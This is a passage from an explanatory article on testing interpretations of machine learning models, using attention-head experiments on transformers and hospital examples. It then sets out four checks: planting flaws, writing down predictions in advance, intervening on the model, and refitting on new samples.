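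A fair test also compares the interpretation with a simpler predictor. The number of layers and the strength of regularisation predicted the behaviour of randomly held-out models with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the attention heads. When every model with a particular combination of these settings was held out, the settings predicted barely better than chance, at 0.54, while the heads still reached 0.73. Examining the heads was therefore most useful for predicting the behaviour of an untested type of model.

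To test whether the heads caused the behaviour, the team forced all heads to spread their attention evenly. The result depended on which type of head a model had. Models with one type then accepted more badly nested strings, as expected if those heads supported the nesting rule, but models with the other type rejected more of them. The second type had therefore been hindering the nesting rule, even though its presence predicted that a model would follow it.

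This reversal appeared when the team classified heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they classified heads by their behaviour on ordinary strings, disrupting either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. The reversal is therefore weaker evidence of prediction without causation than it first seems, but a second experiment also supports the idea. In 79 transformers that turned English statements into questions, an attention pattern predicted which grammatical rule a model would follow on new sentences, with an AUROC of 0.76, but disrupting the pattern changed the models' behaviour by less than one percentage point.

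Li and colleagues suggest that some of these heads may be side effects of learning the rule. Such a side effect can be a useful warning sign, but removing it will not repair the model. The team also needed many models whose behaviour they could measure to find the sign, and a hospital may have only one model.

### Four checks, in order

Ordinary testing should come first. Potts, an interpretability researcher, wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that anyone responsible for judging a model's near-term risks should rely mainly on large teams trying to make it fail. The checks below start with the method behind an interpretation and end with what the interpretation suggests about the world.

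1. Plant flaws. Train some copies of the model on data with an artificial signal, confirm that they rely on it, and mix them with sound copies. Ask someone who knows neither the signal nor which copies are flawed to inspect them all. This measures the detection and false-alarm rates that the skin clinic needed in order to interpret its inspection. If the inspector finds 20 flaws out of 20, the detection rate is at least 86% with 95% confidence, while five out of five shows only that it is at least 55%. These rates apply to similar flaws, so success with a visible tag is little evidence about a blurred background.

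2. Write down predictions before seeing new data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses a translation model with two plausible readings, one in which it uses gender directly and another in which it uses professions as a stand-in. Both readings can be reproducible, so the way to choose between them is to test cases where they predict different outputs. On a ward, a model might respond to low oxygen readings or to how often nurses take them. If a monitor starts to record every patient's oxygen level hourly, the second reading predicts that the model's scores will shift even for patients whose condition has not changed. Include a simple rival prediction, such as one based on the model's settings, and give the interpretation credit only where it does better.

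3. Intervene on the model. Change the input or internal part that supposedly matters, and change others of similar size for comparison. Do this on both ordinary and unfamiliar cases. In the bracket experiment, disrupting attention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, although it had large effects on the new ones. A lack of change is therefore weak evidence that a part is unimportant, because other parts may compensate for it on familiar data. This check is essential before anyone tries to repair a model by removing something.

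4. Refit the model on separate samples and with different random seeds, then compare versions of similar complexity. If a feature disappears, the interpretation may still be right about the original model, but it is poor evidence about the world. If the feature recurs, it is probably not a chance pattern, though it may reflect a bias in how people collected all the data. Records from hospitals with different practices, or a comparison with established facts, can help to separate the two.

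An interpretation that passes these checks can still mislead the people who use it. Before a hospital adopts one, it should show the interpretation to some staff on test cases that include known mistakes by the model, and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who see only the score. The apartment experiments suggest asking staff for their own judgement first and flagging unusual patients.
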